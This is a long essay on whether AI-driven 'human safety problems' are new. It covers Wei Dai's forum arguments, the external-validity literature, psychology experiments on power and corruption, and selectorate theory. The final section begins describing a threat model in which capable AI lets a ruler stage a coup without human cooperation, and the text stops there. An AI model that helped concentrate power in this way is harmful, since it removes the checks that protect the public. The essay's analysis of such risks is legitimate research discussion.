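# Does AI make the failings of powerful people a new problem, or is it ordinary politics and psychology?

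## The claim that people are unsafe, and the objection that this is nothing new

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Most work in the field is about how the AI might go wrong. A smaller body of writing, much of it on the forums where alignment researchers discuss their work, is about the danger from people. They may want terrible things, or come to want them once they hold enough power or find themselves in strange enough circumstances. A *human safety problem* is a way in which people could lead a future shaped by AI to a bad outcome, even if the AI does what they want.

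An AI system's *principal* is the person or group whose instructions or values it acts on, such as one customer, a company or a government. An AI that serves its principal perfectly also acts on the principal's faults, and a more capable AI does so more effectively.

A common response is that this is ordinary politics and psychology. Whether that is right affects who should work on the problem. If human safety problems are old problems, the people who already study tyrants and crowds should handle them, and alignment researchers should keep to machines. If AI changes the conditions under which people go wrong, it is less obvious how to divide the work.

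### Dai's analogy between people and machine-learning systems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, named the idea and set it out in two short posts on the forum LessWrong in December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes him as a long-standing contributor to AI safety and decision theory.

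The argument begins with two related weaknesses of machine learning. A system that learns from examples tends to do well on inputs that resemble them. *Distributional shift* is a change from the conditions in which a system was formed or tested to conditions in which its behaviour is unknown. An adversarial example is an input that someone has searched out or altered so that the system gets it wrong, such as a photograph that looks normal to a person but that an image classifier mislabels. Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of either weakness. He suggested that people consist at least partly of modules resembling machine-learning systems, and that nobody designed those modules with much foresight.

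His leading example is power that arrives faster than moral development. An AI that sincerely serves people could give them so much power, so quickly, that their values no longer apply to the choices they face, or produce essentially random answers. No one has to intend harm for this to happen. A person asks for some capability, the AI supplies it, and the person then faces decisions that neither upbringing nor custom has prepared them for. They decide anyway, and the AI carries out the decision.

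Dai also listed less dramatic ways this could happen. An AI might offer options that parts of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of today's video games and social media. An AI that tries to find out what people most like might, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples against their values. Or it might, while sincerely trying to help, produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. (The other problem he considered neglected was people deliberately using AIs to manipulate one another's values.) In all these cases he worries about *value drift*, a change in what a person or group values that they would not have endorsed beforehand.

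He later added an example in which nobody's values change. In a world without nuclear weapons, someone builds an AI that is very good at developing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if several nations have the AI, and it faithfully serves each of them, the weapons arrive sooner relative to all other intellectual progress, including progress that might have helped people learn to live with them.

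Dai concluded that AI designers should not start by assuming that people are safe. His own proposal relied on *whole brain emulation*, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The emulated people would live together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, out of reach of manipulators, and the AI's final goal would refer to what they would conclude on reflection. Because simulating them would take too much computing power, the AI would learn from living people until it could work from the final goal directly. The AI might then still work as intended even if living people were corrupted.

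Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, at first preferred to trust real people in real circumstances. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique until he underwent it. Dai answered that the emulated people could choose any experience they thought they needed, once they had worked out how to have it safely. Shah withdrew the point. I think the exchange usefully narrows Dai's worry from novelty itself to having to act on it before one is ready.

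### The dispute over the analogy

Shah also thought the analogy was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know and don't know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is strange. He fully expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be badly wrong outside present-day environments. He was less sure that explicit reasoning would be, because it has generalised well to environments far from the ancestral one. Machine-learning systems, by contrast, fail on adversarial examples that are very close to their training data.

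Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason towards a conclusion they already want. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other, or can notice the confusion and still not know what the safe course is. Dai thought this check was often good enough against other people, though it had failed in cases such as Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. He did not expect it to hold against anything that searched harder for weak points. He asked whether machine-learning researchers had tried making different kinds of system check each other. Shah replied that adversarial examples tend to transfer between deep-learning architectures, so combining several mostly does not help. Shah eventually agreed with Dai, on balance, about arguments that are persuasive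 but wrong, though he still held that reasoning has worked well in new situations.

Another forum member, cousin_it, reversed Shah's view, arguing that reflection is dangerous and instinct is the safety check, because people instinctively refuse when a grand theory recommends killing a whole class of people. Dai replied with the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters that the game was saved first or that identical copies are running elsewhere. Human instincts did not develop to handle such cases. Keeping the game running isn't a safe default either, since it could waste resources that might do more good. Dai soon settled on treating intuition and reasoning as checks on each other.

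Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who supported such work but thought his own time was better spent elsewhere, asked what the analogy added. He said that few people deny that humans behave badly on some inputs, and that the available remedies look quite unlike those for security flaws in software. Dai replied that the analogy had changed his view of how common the bad inputs are. He had thought people had something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs, and badly outside it. If so, it isn't enough to fix known faults and carry on, because every move into unfamiliar conditions is suspect until someone shows otherwise.

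The hardest objection in the thread came from a commenter who asked how values could be wrong in the way a classifier is. A classifier can be wrong because there is a fact about what a photograph shows, but it is unclear what a person's values could be wrong about if they are themselves the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but it did not seem right to him to treat near-random responses at the edge of someone's experience as what that person really values. The definition of value drift avoids some of this difficulty by using the person's earlier judgement as the standard, but it may also count a slaveholder's coming to hate slavery as drift, because his earlier self might have rejected the change.

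None of this settles how small the safe region is. Shah's point about reasoning is evidence that it is not tiny, since the descendants of small foraging bands now run courts and cities. But it is better evidence about competence than about values, because people disagree about what it would mean for values to have generalised well. Dai has since asked for empirical research on how serious the problem is.

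### Carelessness, malice and strange situations

In 2019 Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, listed six reasons people gave for caring about AI safety. One was "the human safety problem", which he credited largely to Dai. It holds that no human is safe, where a safe person is one who could be given absolute power and would produce a good long-term future. Part of the argument is the familiar idea that power corrupts, but Ngo found another version stronger. In that version, people can be treated as agents with coherent goals in everyday life, but not in extreme cases, such as an unusual moral predicament or a brain that runs for a billion years. Yet a good future may require some person, or a succession of people, to keep acceptable values over enormous spans of time.

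Ngo listed misuse as a separate category that included people who build terrible weapons with AI's help, regimes that automate surveillance and enforcement, and hackers who attack infrastructure.

Dai asked where the boundary lay. Suppose people carelessly invent a technology that destroys them. Everyone would call it a failure of AI safety if an AI did the same while pursuing a harmless goal, so Dai asked why the human case should not be called a failure of human safety. A commenter named ESRogs suggested that misuse brings to mind people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, whereas the human safety problem is the possibility that *nobody* stays careful and benevolent, given enough power and a weird enough situation. Ngo endorsed this and proposed a test case in which a few wise and kindly people rule the world with an AI that obeys their practical commands but cannot help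 them with ethics. The worry about human safety remains in that case, even though the worry about misuse goes away.

Dai accepted the distinction but wanted one name for both, as "AI safety" covers short-term and long-term problems. He had written mostly about the long term because the short-term dangers were already widely recognised. His broader usage is practical because it lets us discuss everyday and exotic failings without assuming they have different causes.

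Ngo later noted on his list that he no longer really thinks of the human safety problem as an AI safety problem. He did not explain why. He may still think the problem is real and serious, and he had already suggested in his original entry that it might be possible to postpone it until civilisation is stable.

Dai has kept the issue on his agenda. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* he argued that some dangers are obscure to the people who make the key decisions, and that making such dangers understandable matters more than working on them directly. His follow-up of November 2025, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, sorts years of his writing under four headings. One is human-AI safety, which he describes as extreme risks arising from the interaction between human nature and AI design. It covers conflicts between people's values, the pursuit of status, and distributional shift.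 Under distributional shift he includes both manipulation and the effect of power, which "corrupts (or reveals)". He lists the concentration of power through economies of scale elsewhere, under strategy. Dai thus separates how someone comes to hold great power from what holding it does to them. Because he locates the danger in the interaction between people and AI, he does not have to claim that human nature has changed.

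### The objection

The objection is that little in these examples looks new. Tyranny, vanity and manipulation appear throughout recorded history. Political scientists study how rulers win power and what restrains them. Psychologists study obedience, persuasion and self-deception, and lawyers have spent centuries designing courts and constitutions on the assumption that no officeholder is safe. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay about what a ruler might do with a loyal superintelligent AI, describes some historical cases. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for rubber. A Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. Greed explains the first case and bad incentives explain the second, so neither needs an explanation specific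 to AI.

Dai's own examples also support the objection. Nazism and cults arose without AI, and he conceded that new addictions would too. On this view, "distributional shift" is a technical label for things that other people understand better. A researcher trained in neural networks has no particular preparation for studying despots, and is likely to rediscover, slowly and badly, what historians already know.

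That is a strong case, though the disciplines it appeals to have not solved the problems they study. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), agrees that humanity has long experience of human intelligence going wrong, but adds that this experience took thousands of years to acquire and that people still have not worked out how to get along. There may also be gaps in what the disciplines cover. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* complains that almost nobody is working on how to define manipulation and get people to adopt good norms of discussion. This is too strong as a claim about manipulation in general, since philosophers have written about its definition for decades. It is more plausible as a claim about agreements that people could enforce in a world full of AI.

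### The reply, in steps

A more ambitious reply tries to show that existing expertise is less useful here than it appears. Set out in full, it runs:

1. AI creates conditions that no person or society has lived under.
2. Those conditions cause failures that past research does not cover.
3. Past research is therefore a poor guide to them.
4. The people trained in that research therefore have little head start.
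5. The objection to technical researchers working on the problem therefore weakens.

Each step can fail separately, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the rest.

Much of the writing supports only the claim that conditions are new. *The Alignment Trap* argues that even the most efficient human organisations have limits of speed and coordination that naturally check power, and that perfectly loyal and seamlessly coordinated AI systems could remove those checks. Barak points to AI's different profile of skills, its integration with other systems and how fast it changes. He is writing about the risks of AI in general, and those remarks don't show that people would fail in unfamiliar ways.

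AI may change the conditions in which powerful people act without changing why they fail. A ruler with robot soldiers might be cruel for the same reasons as a ruler with human soldiers, but meet less resistance. In that case, existing research still explains the cruelty, even if the old remedies no longer work.

A lack of precedent also doesn't make all past research useless. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that no ruler has ever held secure, absolute power, so past rulers offer only tangential evidence. It therefore turns to psychology and predicts that secure power would tend to make most people better, though it acknowledges that the psychological literature supports this only indirectly. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* is much less hopeful. It imagines a three-year-old with unlimited power, whose development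 would probably depend on the child's whims, and finds it similarly unclear whether an adult would end up anywhere reasonable. Both essays treat the situation as unprecedented but reach different conclusions, so novelty alone can't decide between them.

Historians' and psychologists' training may still be useful where past findings do not carry over. Someone who has spent years working out why officials lied to a dictator knows what to look for in a new kind of entourage, and how to tell a good explanation from a convenient one. Even if historians and psychologists had no head start, machine-learning researchers would not necessarily have one. The argument can remove a reason for keeping technical researchers out, but it would take a further argument to show that they have something to contribute.

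## How to tell a new kind of failure from an old one made larger

Some of the disagreement over human safety problems arises because people mean different things when they call a danger new. Suppose depositors use their phones to empty a bank in an afternoon. One person calls this new because phones are new, and another because no bank has ever lost its deposits so fast. An economist replies that it is an ordinary bank run, since people are withdrawing their money for the usual reason, that they fear others will get theirs out first. A regulator may care only whether the old remedies still work. Deposit insurance does, because insured depositors have no reason to run, but there may no longer be time to wait until the weekend to find the bank a buyer.

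Four questions separate these meanings:

1. Is the cause absent from past cases?
2. Do the conditions lie outside the range of past experience?
3. Does the mechanism behind the known pattern still operate?
4. Do the known remedies still work?

A mechanism is the chain of causes behind a pattern, such as the way fear spreads among depositors. The first two questions are about how unusual a situation is. The other two matter more for deciding how useful existing research is, and their answers lead to three outcomes.

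If the same mechanism is at work and the same remedies still work, the result is *an old failure made larger*. It may do far more harm than earlier failures, but people know why it happens and how to address it, even if they need more of the same remedies.

If the mechanism behind a failure survives but the remedies do not, the result is *an old failure whose remedy is gone*. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a case in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about applying findings from one population to another, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, which at first made rich and poor villagers better off. But landowners now had to clear one crop quickly to plant the next, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. They had previously held feasts for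 the whole village, paid harvest bonuses and made allowances for tenants in bad years, partly to be sure of finding workers later. The machines undermined all of these customs, and the poor lost out without landowners having to become any greedier.

*A new failure* comes from a mechanism that no past case displayed. In the nineteenth century, labourers who dug bridge foundations in chambers of compressed air fell ill after they came up. Nitrogen had dissolved in their blood under pressure and formed bubbles when the pressure dropped. This mechanism was different from the exhaustion and foul air that explained much other sickness among labourers. Physiologists worked out the cause using what chemists already knew about gases, so even a new failure may be explainable with an existing science.

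### When a finding carries over

Researchers in medicine and economics often face a version of the third question, because they want to apply what they learn about one group of people to another. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, separates the claim that "it works somewhere" from the claim that "it will work for us". A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, can establish that the treatment worked for some of the people in the trial. Guidelines usually advise applying the result to settings that resemble the trial. Cartwright finds this advice hard to follow, because researchers run trials when they don't know all the factors that matter, and that makes it hard for them to judge whether another setting is similar in the right ways.

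Similarity is also unnecessary when a cause has a stable power to produce its effect, which Cartwright calls a capacity. The Heimlich manoeuvre, which clears a blocked airway, depends on anatomy that almost everyone shares, so it should help people quite unlike anyone in a study. A capacity still needs the right helping factors, and other causes can overwhelm it. For example, a magnet lifts only metal objects, and not even those if gravity is too strong. Cartwright adds that a handful of trials cannot establish a capacity, because that usually requires some understanding of why the cause should have the effect.

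If she is right, listing the differences between a future ruler and past ones does little to discredit what historians know about rulers. A difference matters when it removes something that a finding depends on. How researchers state the finding also matters. *Warranting the use of causal claims* points out that they often describe a cause too concretely for the finding to apply elsewhere. "Palace guards restrain kings" is little use in a country that has neither. "Rulers hold back when the people they depend on can refuse" might apply there, and it indicates what would have to change for it to stop being true.

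The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the problem a mathematical form. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the answer is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

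The left side is the probability of outcome *y* in New York if everyone there received treatment *x*. On the right, *z* stands for an age group. The first term is the Los Angeles result for that group, and the second is the share of New Yorkers who belong to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment cures 60 per cent of younger patients and 20 per cent of older ones. If 70 per cent of people in Los Angeles are younger, the overall cure rate there is 48 per cent. If only 40 per cent of New Yorkers are younger, the rate in New York is 36 per cent. The overall figure from Los Angeles is therefore wrong for New York, but the research can still be used there with New York's own age figures.

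Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded skill in the language instead of age. Skill tends to go with age but has no influence on the treatment or the outcome, and it differs between the cities. The Los Angeles figure carries over unchanged if the ages are the same and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, but it may need correcting if skill levels differ because New Yorkers are older. The available data could look the same either way, so the researchers have to know why skill levels differ.

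The saying that power corrupts raises the same difficulty. Many powerful people have behaved terribly, perhaps because power changed them, or perhaps because ruthless people are better at getting it. Both explanations fit many of the same cases, but they lead to different predictions about an ordinary person whom an AI suddenly makes powerful. More examples of bad rulers would help settle the question only if they fit one explanation better than the other.

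To decide whether a result from one population applies to another, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of the causes and mark each mechanism that might differ between the two. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. "Everything will be different" is a very strong claim because it requires marking every mechanism, and then knowledge of one population is no help with the other. Someone who knows the subject has to decide where the marks belong, because the method cannot determine that.

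Steel calls a related difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Researchers extrapolate because they cannot study the target directly, but to show that the same mechanism operates there, they seem to need the knowledge they lack. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that some recent methods in economics have this problem, because they require so much information about the target population that a researcher who had it could work out the effect without the original experiment.

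Steel's solution, as Trott explains it, is to compare only the stages of a process at which important differences are likely to appear. Aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. They could not ethically feed aflatoxins to people to see which animal was the better model, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, while rats and humans did not, which made the rat the better model. Predicting behaviour under conditions that do not yet exist is harder, because the toxicologists at least had human cells to examine. But researchers can still look for stages of the process that exist today, such as how people respond to advisers who always agree with them.

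### The Phillips curve

Economists have already seen a change in conditions undo a well-known regularity. In 1958 A. W. Phillips published a study showing that, between 1861 and 1957, British wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Other economists built similar relationships, known as Phillips curves, into their forecasting models. The models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

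Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why this might not work. He imagined sellers in many separate markets who see the price of their own good but not the general level of prices. When a seller's price goes up, it may be because people want more of that good, or because all prices are rising. Sellers guess that it is partly the first, and produce more. Lucas's equation, with all quantities in logarithms, is

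$$y_t = \theta\beta\,(P_t - \bar{P}_t) + y_{pt}$$

Here *y* is output, *P* is the general price level, *P* with a bar is the level people expected, and the last term is the normal trend of output. *β* measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own good has become more valuable, and *θ* is the share of a price surprise that they attribute to their own market. That share shrinks as the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers learn that a higher price is weak evidence of demand for their own good.

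Output therefore depends on unexpected inflation. If people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 5 per cent, output rises above its trend. If the government then keeps inflation at 5 per cent, people come to expect it and output returns to its trend. An economist whose data came only from years of steady expectations would see a reliable link between inflation and output, and no sign that the link would disappear once a government relied on it.

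On the first question, the cause was old. Governments had caused inflation many times before, and Lucas thought the hope of a permanent boom from permanent inflation was probably ancient too. But a lasting rise in expected inflation lay outside the experience that the models captured, partly because forecasters rarely used figures from before 1947. Once people expected inflation, they no longer mistook it for demand for their own goods, so the mechanism behind the curve stopped operating and inflation stopped working as a remedy for unemployment. Unemployment itself was familiar, so this was an old failure for which a remedy no longer worked.

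Economists could repair their existing theory instead of starting again. The sellers in Lucas's model do the best they can with what they know, both before and after the policy changes. Lucas proposed modelling how people's behaviour depends on the government's policy rule, so that economists could estimate how it would change under a new rule. Humphrey (1986), in *From Trade-offs to Policy Ineffectiveness*, traces the repairs from the simple trade-off to a curve that took account of expectations, and then to the theory that people form their expectations rationally.

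Lucas also said that earlier economists, including Frank Knight in 1921, had already implied nearly all of his critique. Economists who relied on the statistical pattern were in trouble, but those who had thought about why people respond to prices had much of what they needed. Past research may therefore still be a useful guide to a world with AI, because a theory can hold even when new conditions make the pattern it explains useless.

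The repair had limits. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict how people would respond to a rule they understood, but not to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. His example was the investment tax credit that the United States introduced in 1962. To estimate its effect accurately, economists would need to know what rule firms thought the government was following, which was difficult or perhaps impossible to work out because the policy was new. Firms' expectations could matter a great deal, since on one set of assumptions a credit that comes and goes had about 4.5 times the effect of one that firms believe to be permanent, though Lucas expected a more realistic model to give a smaller figure.

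The evidence also didn't always fit the theory neatly. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that this directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. Even a good account of how a pattern could break doesn't show that it has broken, or how long it will take to break.

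### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Many claims about AI and human failings concern amounts, such as more power or faster thought. A sceptic can always say that these are just more of something familiar. The usual answer is that a large enough difference of degree becomes a difference of kind, as arguably happened with nuclear weapons, which led to a new field of strategy.

Sometimes that answer is right. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, describes a hypothetical training scheme that helps a small group of workers get skilled jobs. If the government extends it to every worker, everyone may become more skilled while the average effect on job placement falls to zero. Only the number of trainees has changed. But skilled jobs are limited, and the first trainees got them because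 the training put them ahead of other applicants, which it no longer does once everyone has it.

The example is convincing because it identifies the mechanism that stops working. A large change alone does not show a new kind of failure. Cartwright's magnet fails under very strong gravity even though it pulls as hard as before, and a stronger magnet would work. Similarly, a court with ten times as many cases may need ten times as many judges, but extra judges will not help if nobody has to obey its orders. Someone who claims that AI creates a difference of kind should be able to say which mechanism stops working and why more of the old remedy would not be enough.

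It may seem unfair to ask this about events that nobody has yet imagined. Rohin Shah raised this difficulty in another exchange with Wei Dai in 2018, who had asked whether it would be easy to stop well-meaning AIs from corrupting human values. Shah was not sure. He thought an AI with general intelligence could look at how people had responded to similar events and fairly easily learn that power corrupts and that people have not liked the results. It would then at least know to be less confident about giving someone a great deal of power. But he conceded that some future events might be impossible to infer from the past, and he did not know how to deal with those.

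Dai doubted even the hopeful part, because to protect people in general, the AI would have to predict which technologies or choices would change their values for the worse, and those predictions would also be subject to distributional shift. Shah replied that he had been thinking of one person who amasses a lot of power. He agreed that predicting how new technologies would change values seemed hard, but said an AI might be able to do it. If it could, he thought, telling whether people would welcome the change would not be too difficult.

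Shah's concession is a good reason to be cautious about entering unfamiliar conditions, even when nobody can name what will go wrong. It is a weaker reason to set aside what historians and psychologists know, because an event can be unprecedented as a whole and still depend on familiar mechanisms, as the bank run carried out by phone does.

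## Rulers who no longer need other people's cooperation

A ruler with an army of obedient machines would be unprecedented, but the ruler would still be a person, and psychologists have tested for decades how power affects people. Political scientists have worked out why even brutal rulers must keep some people satisfied. If AI frees a ruler from that need, more depends on the ruler's character and on whether having that much power changes it.

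### Experiments on whether power corrupts

Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. They note that power usually makes people feel entitled, but that its consequences are not always predictably bad.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a well-known 1972 experiment by the psychologist David Kipnis, in which 28 business students acted as supervisors in a simulated workplace. Half of them could raise pay, cut it or transfer workers. These supervisors made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 16 per cent of them. The other half had no such powers, so they used persuasion every time.

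The opinions the supervisors formed of their workers are more revealing. Supervisors with formal powers gave their workers lower ratings and tended to attribute the workers' efforts to pay or other outside pressures. About five of the 14 supervisors with formal powers (35 per cent) wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with about eleven of the 14 other supervisors (79 per cent).

MacLellan could find no published replication of Kipnis's study, so he tried a small one with seven students. Those with formal powers hardly ever threatened anyone, and he suggested that management norms had changed. But he counted only threats as uses of power, even though every student who could offer a raise offered one. His pilot is too small and measures too little to count against Kipnis.

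In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed a general explanation for such findings. They argued that power brings rewards and freedom, so powerful people focus on what they might gain and act with less inhibition. People with little power face more threats and punishment, so they think more deliberately and pay more attention to other people's interests. On this account, a supervisor can behave worse without becoming cruel, by ceasing to notice people who can do nothing in return. The article is a theory and a review, so its strength depends on the experiments it draws on.

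If power frees people to act on what they want, as the same theory holds, it might also lead decent people to act more decently. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested this by measuring *moral identity*, which is how much being caring, fair, generous and so on matters to someone's sense of self.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment with 102 undergraduates. Some wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. Taking more points improved a student's odds of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody would win, and nobody knew the limit. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about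 feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

The researchers also surveyed 173 working adults. Assertive people were more likely than passive ones to admit cheating their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one. This fits the experiment's results, though a survey cannot show that power caused the difference.

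In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people actual power over money instead of asking them to remember having power. For their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader decided alone how to divide money with one or three anonymous followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Leaders could keep the default division or choose a selfish option, which gave them 50 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180.

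Leaders with one follower and no very selfish option had an estimated 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. The estimate rose to about 60 per cent for leaders with either more followers or a very selfish option, and to 78 per cent for those with both.

The second experiment tested whether people would break their own rules. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader ought to do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. The researchers then made 168 of them leaders for 15 rounds, and gave some of them two more followers after the fifth round and the very selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. People who scored as honest on a personality test behaved better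 at first, but power affected them just as much. Power had a stronger effect on people with more testosterone.

The results about honesty are hard to reconcile with those about moral identity, although the two traits are not the same. Another difficulty is that Bendahan and colleagues kept the followers' total loss constant when they added followers. A leader with three followers took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one person, which may have felt less harsh. The very selfish option also paid three times as much as the ordinary selfish one, so some leaders may have had the same scruples throughout but faced a bigger temptation. This may not matter much for predicting how rulers behave, because rulers face very big temptations.

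### Failed replications

Other findings about power have held up poorly. In a 2006 study, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. People who had recalled a time when they had power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their point of view and backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective.

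Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the letter test. They saw a trend in the predicted direction among American participants online, but not in their other samples.

In another of the 2006 experiments, participants who felt powerful seemed worse at judging how a colleague would read an ambiguous message. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated that experiment with 2,969 people as part of Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same experiments. The original difference between the groups was large, at 0.77 standard deviations. The new estimate was 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10), so any real effect is probably tiny.

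The usual method of making people feel powerful may be unreliable. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell ran three preregistered experiments for *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* In two, the standard exercises did not noticeably change participants' sense of power. In the third, a modified exercise worked, but participants who felt powerful cared no less about their reputations.

Defenders of the method can point to *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, in which Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found in four experiments that recalling power has a weaker or even opposite effect when people struggle to think of an example. That could explain some of the failures. It also makes the method a poor basis for predictions about heads of state, who can easily think of times when they had power.

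These failures weaken some findings more than others. The undergraduates in the moral identity experiment only recalled having power, so that result needs repeating. The Swiss leaders actually had power, so the evidence against recall exercises has little bearing on the findings about them. A field experiment in ordinary workplaces, described on the London School of Economics blog, also provides some support. On days when researchers had made them feel powerful, people reported treating their co-workers more abusively and felt that others were ruder to them.

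### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Bad rulers may have had their failings before they gained power. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a German study that compared 76 people imprisoned for serious white-collar crimes with 150 managers who were not in prison, and found that the prisoners were more narcissistic. The study doesn't show whether narcissists are more likely to seek positions in which they can steal, or more likely to steal once they get there.

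Leaders in the Swiss experiments were chosen at random, so ambition cannot explain why those with more power behaved worse. But rulers do not get power by chance. A political system may first promote people who want power too much, and having power may then make them worse.

The kind of power may matter too. *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (University of Kent, 2018) reports three studies that Aleksandra Cichocka and Aleksandra Cislak led in Poland and the United States. Power over other people was associated with more aggression and exploitation, while control over one's own life was associated with less. High office usually provides both kinds of power, and an army of machines would too.

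All of these experiments are very different from controlling a state. Leaders in the longer Swiss experiment earned about $59 on average. They held power for a single session, under rules others enforced, and the worst they could do was leave someone with less money. None of them had years to get used to power or an AI adviser that flattered them.

In one respect, however, the Swiss leaders were more like a ruler with a machine army than like any dictator in history. They needed nothing from their followers, who could not strike, desert or join a rival.

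### Why dictators need other people

A dictator needs other people to arrest crowds, collect taxes and guard the palace, and has to give them a reason to do it. A ruler's *winning coalition* is the people whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few generals and the head of the secret police in a military dictatorship.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues built a general theory on this idea in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want to stay in office and will spend money to do so. A ruler can buy public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water, or reward supporters privately with cash, contracts or permission to steal. The ruler can keep whatever is left.

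Suppose a ruler has $100 million, enough to build a water system worth $150,000 to every resident, including the ruler's essential supporters. If there are 1,000 supporters, dividing the money equally would give each of them only $100,000, so the ruler should build the water system. If there are ten, the ruler could give each of them as much as $10 million, but $150,000 each would please them as much as the water system. The ruler can therefore pay them $1.5 million in total and keep the other $98.5 million.

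| Supporters the ruler must keep | Equal share of $100 million | Cash that would please them as much as the water system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $150 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| 0 | nobody to pay | nothing |

In this simple version, the ruler should provide a public good when

$$vW > c$$

where *v* is what the good is worth to each supporter, *W* is the number of supporters in the winning coalition, and *c* is what the good costs. The water system is worth building once there are 667 supporters. The ruler with 1,000 supporters may care nothing for the public, but the public gets clean water anyway, because pleasing so many supporters one at a time costs more.

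If the ruler needs nobody, *W* is zero, and the ruler doesn't need to provide public goods to stay in power. The ruler might still provide one out of kindness, or build a statue, or spend the money on hurting people. The theory can't predict which, because it explains what rulers do by what they need from others.

The theory is named after the *selectorate*, the larger group from which a ruler could draw supporters. Suppose a ruler needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 10,000. If one of the ten helps a rival to power, and the rival then picks ten supporters at random, that person has a one in 1,000 chance of being picked. If rulers need 1,000 supporters from the same 10,000, the chance is one in ten. Supporters who are easy to replace therefore have more reason to stay loyal, and a ruler can pay them less. AI could weaken a general's position in the same way even before it replaces the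 general, because a ruler who could use a machine instead has less reason to bargain.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) argued that much of its statistical support disappeared once they controlled properly for how democratic a country was, and the researchers who developed the theory responded with new tests. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them makes governments behave better. The dispute does not affect the more basic point that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation.

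### How AI could remove that need

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can operate robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. These systems would be far more capable than those that existed when the report was published.

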